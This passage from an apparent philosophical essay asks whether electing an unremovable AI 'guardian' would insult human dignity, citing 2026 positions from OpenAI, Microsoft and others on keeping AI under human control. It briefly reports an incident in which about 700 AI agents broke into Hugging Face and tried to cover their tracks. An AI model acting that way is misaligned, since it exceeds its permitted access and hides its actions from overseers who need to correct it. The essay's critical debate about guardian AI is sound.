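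If failing to help can show disrespect, refusing help might show a lack of self-respect. A man who won't call an ambulance for his chest pains because he thinks he isn't worth the fuss undervalues himself, much as Hill's servile characters do. People who turned down protection from engineered plagues because they thought their survival unimportant would be making the same mistake.

Pride is a more likely motive. A father at a crowded pool might resent having a lifeguard because he can watch his own children. He has self-respect, but his children bear the risk. Someone who voted against version 1 only because a veto sounded humiliating would be in a similar position, since many of the people she left unprotected would be children.

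There are also good reasons for refusing help. A woman who is learning to cook might refuse to let her mother finish the sauce, even though her mother would do it better, because she wants to make it herself. People could refuse to hand over their budgets and schools to a guardian for the same reason, and accept that they would run some of them worse.

### What every child would learn

Many people have a low opinion of humanity, which does little harm while it stays private. If the guardian's charter began with "humans judge badly," that opinion would become the official view. Schools would have to teach it, because children would ask why a machine was in charge.

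A ten-year-old in a democracy now learns that she will be able to vote one day. Under versions 3 and 4, her teacher would have to explain that people like her can't judge important matters well, though she took no part in the vote that settled this. Being told so might also make her a worse judge, in which case the charter would have helped produce the evidence for its opening sentence. In the same way, a boy whose family keeps calling him clumsy may stop offering to carry the plates.

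Supporters could soften the sentence to "the guardian judges better than humans". That would be kinder, because humans could still judge well. But on Cornell's theory, the claim to know better is what insults people, and the new wording would keep that claim.

A guardian with the powers in version 3 would also change people's position, whatever the charter said. Suppose that 300 villagers own a shop together and argue every month about what it should stock. They sell it to a supermarket chain, and the bread gets better and cheaper. Each villager had only one vote in 300, so none of them has lost much influence. But the old manager had to answer to them, and the new one treats them as customers. A villager could mind that change even though the bread is better. Under version 3, citizens would likewise have a government that looks after them but no longer answers to them.

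This argument is weaker for people who have never ruled jointly with others, such as someone living under a dictator. The guardian vote might be the first free vote of her life, and the guardian would replace a ruler who has a much lower opinion of her and no interest in her welfare. She might well see becoming a ward as a rise in status. She could still complain that she had hoped to help govern her country and was offered only a kinder ruler.

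### Dignity or safety?

OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, but on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up "humanity's control over its own future". As Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obeyed it.

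OpenAI's main reason for limiting superintelligence seems to be safety. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI would also let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Better safety methods would make a guardian less dangerous but no less demeaning to its wards. Still, the opening of OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also mentions preserving individual agency and freedom, which people could lose even under a perfectly safe guardian.

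Altman had come closer to an argument from dignity earlier that month. According to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, he wrote that OpenAI opposed a future in which humans do the tasks that AI considers worth rewarding. People in that future could be safe and well paid, so he must have been objecting to their status. He added that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", which seems to rule out ceding it by vote. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports a more practical fear, that people might give up control "intentionally or accidentally" and then be unable to recover it. This fear is an objection to version 4 in particular.

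In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that would rule out a guardian more directly. It intends to use the code in developing its models from 2027. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). They must also keep within their operators' limits and may not expand their own goals, according to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). A nuclear veto would be useless if the president whose missiles it blocked could switch it off, so a Microsoft model could serve as the guardian in version 1 only if somebody else, such as an international assembly, controlled the switch.

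A guardian could accept the draft's declaration that "People matter more than AI", which sounds like a claim about dignity, just as a nanny may think the children matter more than she does and still decide when they go to bed. The obstacle to a guardian is the draft's further requirement that AI always remain subordinate to humanity. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, explained the urgency by citing a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks.

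People's reasons for refusing a guardian matter, because a safety objection no longer applies once the guardian has proved safe. The guardian in the vote is assumed to be safe, so anyone who would still refuse it needs another reason, such as Fei-Fei Li's appeal to dignity.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* doesn't fully settle whether people may vote for a guardian. It calls human control "non-negotiable", but it also says humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". People who may delegate decisions could presumably choose version 1, but if control is non-negotiable, they couldn't choose version 4, however large the majority. The declaration also says humans should be able to override AI systems, and under version 3 they would have to wait up to ten years to do so.

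### Two verdicts on each ballot

Whether a particular ballot demeans people depends partly on why paternalism is wrong. Cholbi thinks it is wrong because it intrudes on people's judgment, while Cornell thinks it is wrong because of the message it sends. As before, 49 of every 100 people vote yes and 21 vote no.

| Version | What changes | Intrusion-based verdict | Message-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
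| 1 | Nothing yet | Not paternalism | No insult |
| 2 | The reason | Not paternalism | The sentence on the ballot insults people, but the vetoes don't |
| 3 | The scope | Wrongs the 21, and perhaps others | The guardian's powers insult people too |
| 4 | The term | Wrongs anyone who ever wants the guardian gone | The insult extends to everyone not yet born |

Version 1 protects people from one another, much as a red light does. The light stops each driver to protect whoever is crossing her path. She also benefits when it stops other drivers, but justifying it doesn't require assuming that she judges her own safety poorly. The nuclear veto likewise stops each government to protect other people. Everyone benefits, but that doesn't make the veto a restraint on humanity for humanity's own good.

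One objection is that a launch might be suicidal, so by stopping it the guardian may save people's lives against their will. Suppose the citizens of a small country would rather risk destruction than live under a foreign power, and the guardian stops their missiles. The veto would be justified even if only the people in the target cities were in danger, so the guardian doesn't need to claim to know what is good for the small country's citizens.

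On the message-based theory, a critic could object that giving the vetoes to a machine instead of human inspectors might imply that no human deserves the responsibility. But people might choose a machine because every human inspector is a citizen of some country, and a machine might be the only neutral party available. Similarly, when two strangers buy and sell a house, a third party often holds the money until both have signed, and neither takes this as a comment on their intelligence.

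In Version 2, the reason for the same vetoes is different: humans judge badly. The intrusion-based verdict can be defended against the objection that the voters now want protection from their own decisions as well as other people's. The 49 asked for that protection, and stopping any of the 21 from launching a missile still protects other people.

Voters who approve version 2 both create the vetoes and adopt a sentence about humanity. The first ballot's reason still justifies the vetoes, but nobody needs to adopt the sentence to prevent a nuclear war. On the message-based theory, deleting the sentence would therefore remove the insult.

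A defender of version 2 could say that the sentence has a narrower meaning when it appears beside two vetoes. A president with ten minutes to decide whether a radar warning is genuine may well judge badly, as might anyone else, and saying so is a comment on her situation and hardly an insult. But the drafters could have stated this narrower meaning if they intended it.

The narrow reading is impossible in Version 3, because nobody has to settle a school budget in ten minutes. The guardian would also do many things for people's own good. If it taxed sugar to improve people's health, it would override the 21, who never authorized the guardian, on a matter that mainly concerns them. It might also wrong the children once they have grown up, and some of the 49, depending on whether a vote can stand in for their judgment on measures they didn't foresee.

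Democratic governments also tax sugar against the wishes of a minority, but that minority can campaign against the minister, stand for election or get the law changed next year. Under version 3, they could petition the guardian, but nobody could outvote it until its term ended. The guardian would therefore be a more serious intrusion than ordinary government, though the difference may be one of degree.

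The guardian's powers would now be insulting even if the drafters removed the sentence from the ballot, because deciding everything important implies wholesale superiority. The best reply is that people often delegate work they could do themselves. A woman who owns a vineyard might hire a manager because she would rather paint, and the drafters could have given a similar reason, that most people would rather not read treaties. But the painter can still forbid her manager to sell the lower field, because her love of painting is no reason to let him overrule her. People who only wanted to avoid the work of government would also have kept the last word. If an elected assembly could overrule the guardian, version 3 would imply much less about human judgment.

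The vote every ten years showed some trust in people to judge the guardian, and version 4 removes it. By making the guardian a permanent ruler over every major question, version 4 also extends the claim about bad judgment to future generations and implies that they will never learn enough to govern themselves. A narrower permanent arrangement need not be insulting. If the two vetoes in version 1 were permanent, they would resemble a permanent ban on slavery, which doesn't insult anyone.

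A supporter could answer that a permanent commitment can express respect, as a marriage vow does. But spouses make the same promise to each other and can usually divorce if the marriage goes badly. The wards in version 4 would have no comparable way out.

On an intrusion-based theory, version 4 wrongs anyone who later wants to govern herself and can't. The best objection, from Bentham's Bulldog, is that leaving power with humans can be just as hard to undo, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. Forethought's podcast discussed whether people should be able to take back control or "tie ourselves to the mast". There is some case for binding ourselves, because a ten-year term would give anyone who wants unrestricted use of nuclear missiles a date to prepare for.

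That is a better argument for making the vetoes permanent than for version 4. Human institutions can last for centuries, but each generation has some chance of changing them, and under version 4 it would have none. If the transfer to AI comes early, Bentham's Bulldog recommends keeping that chance by including a legal process through which people could take power back.
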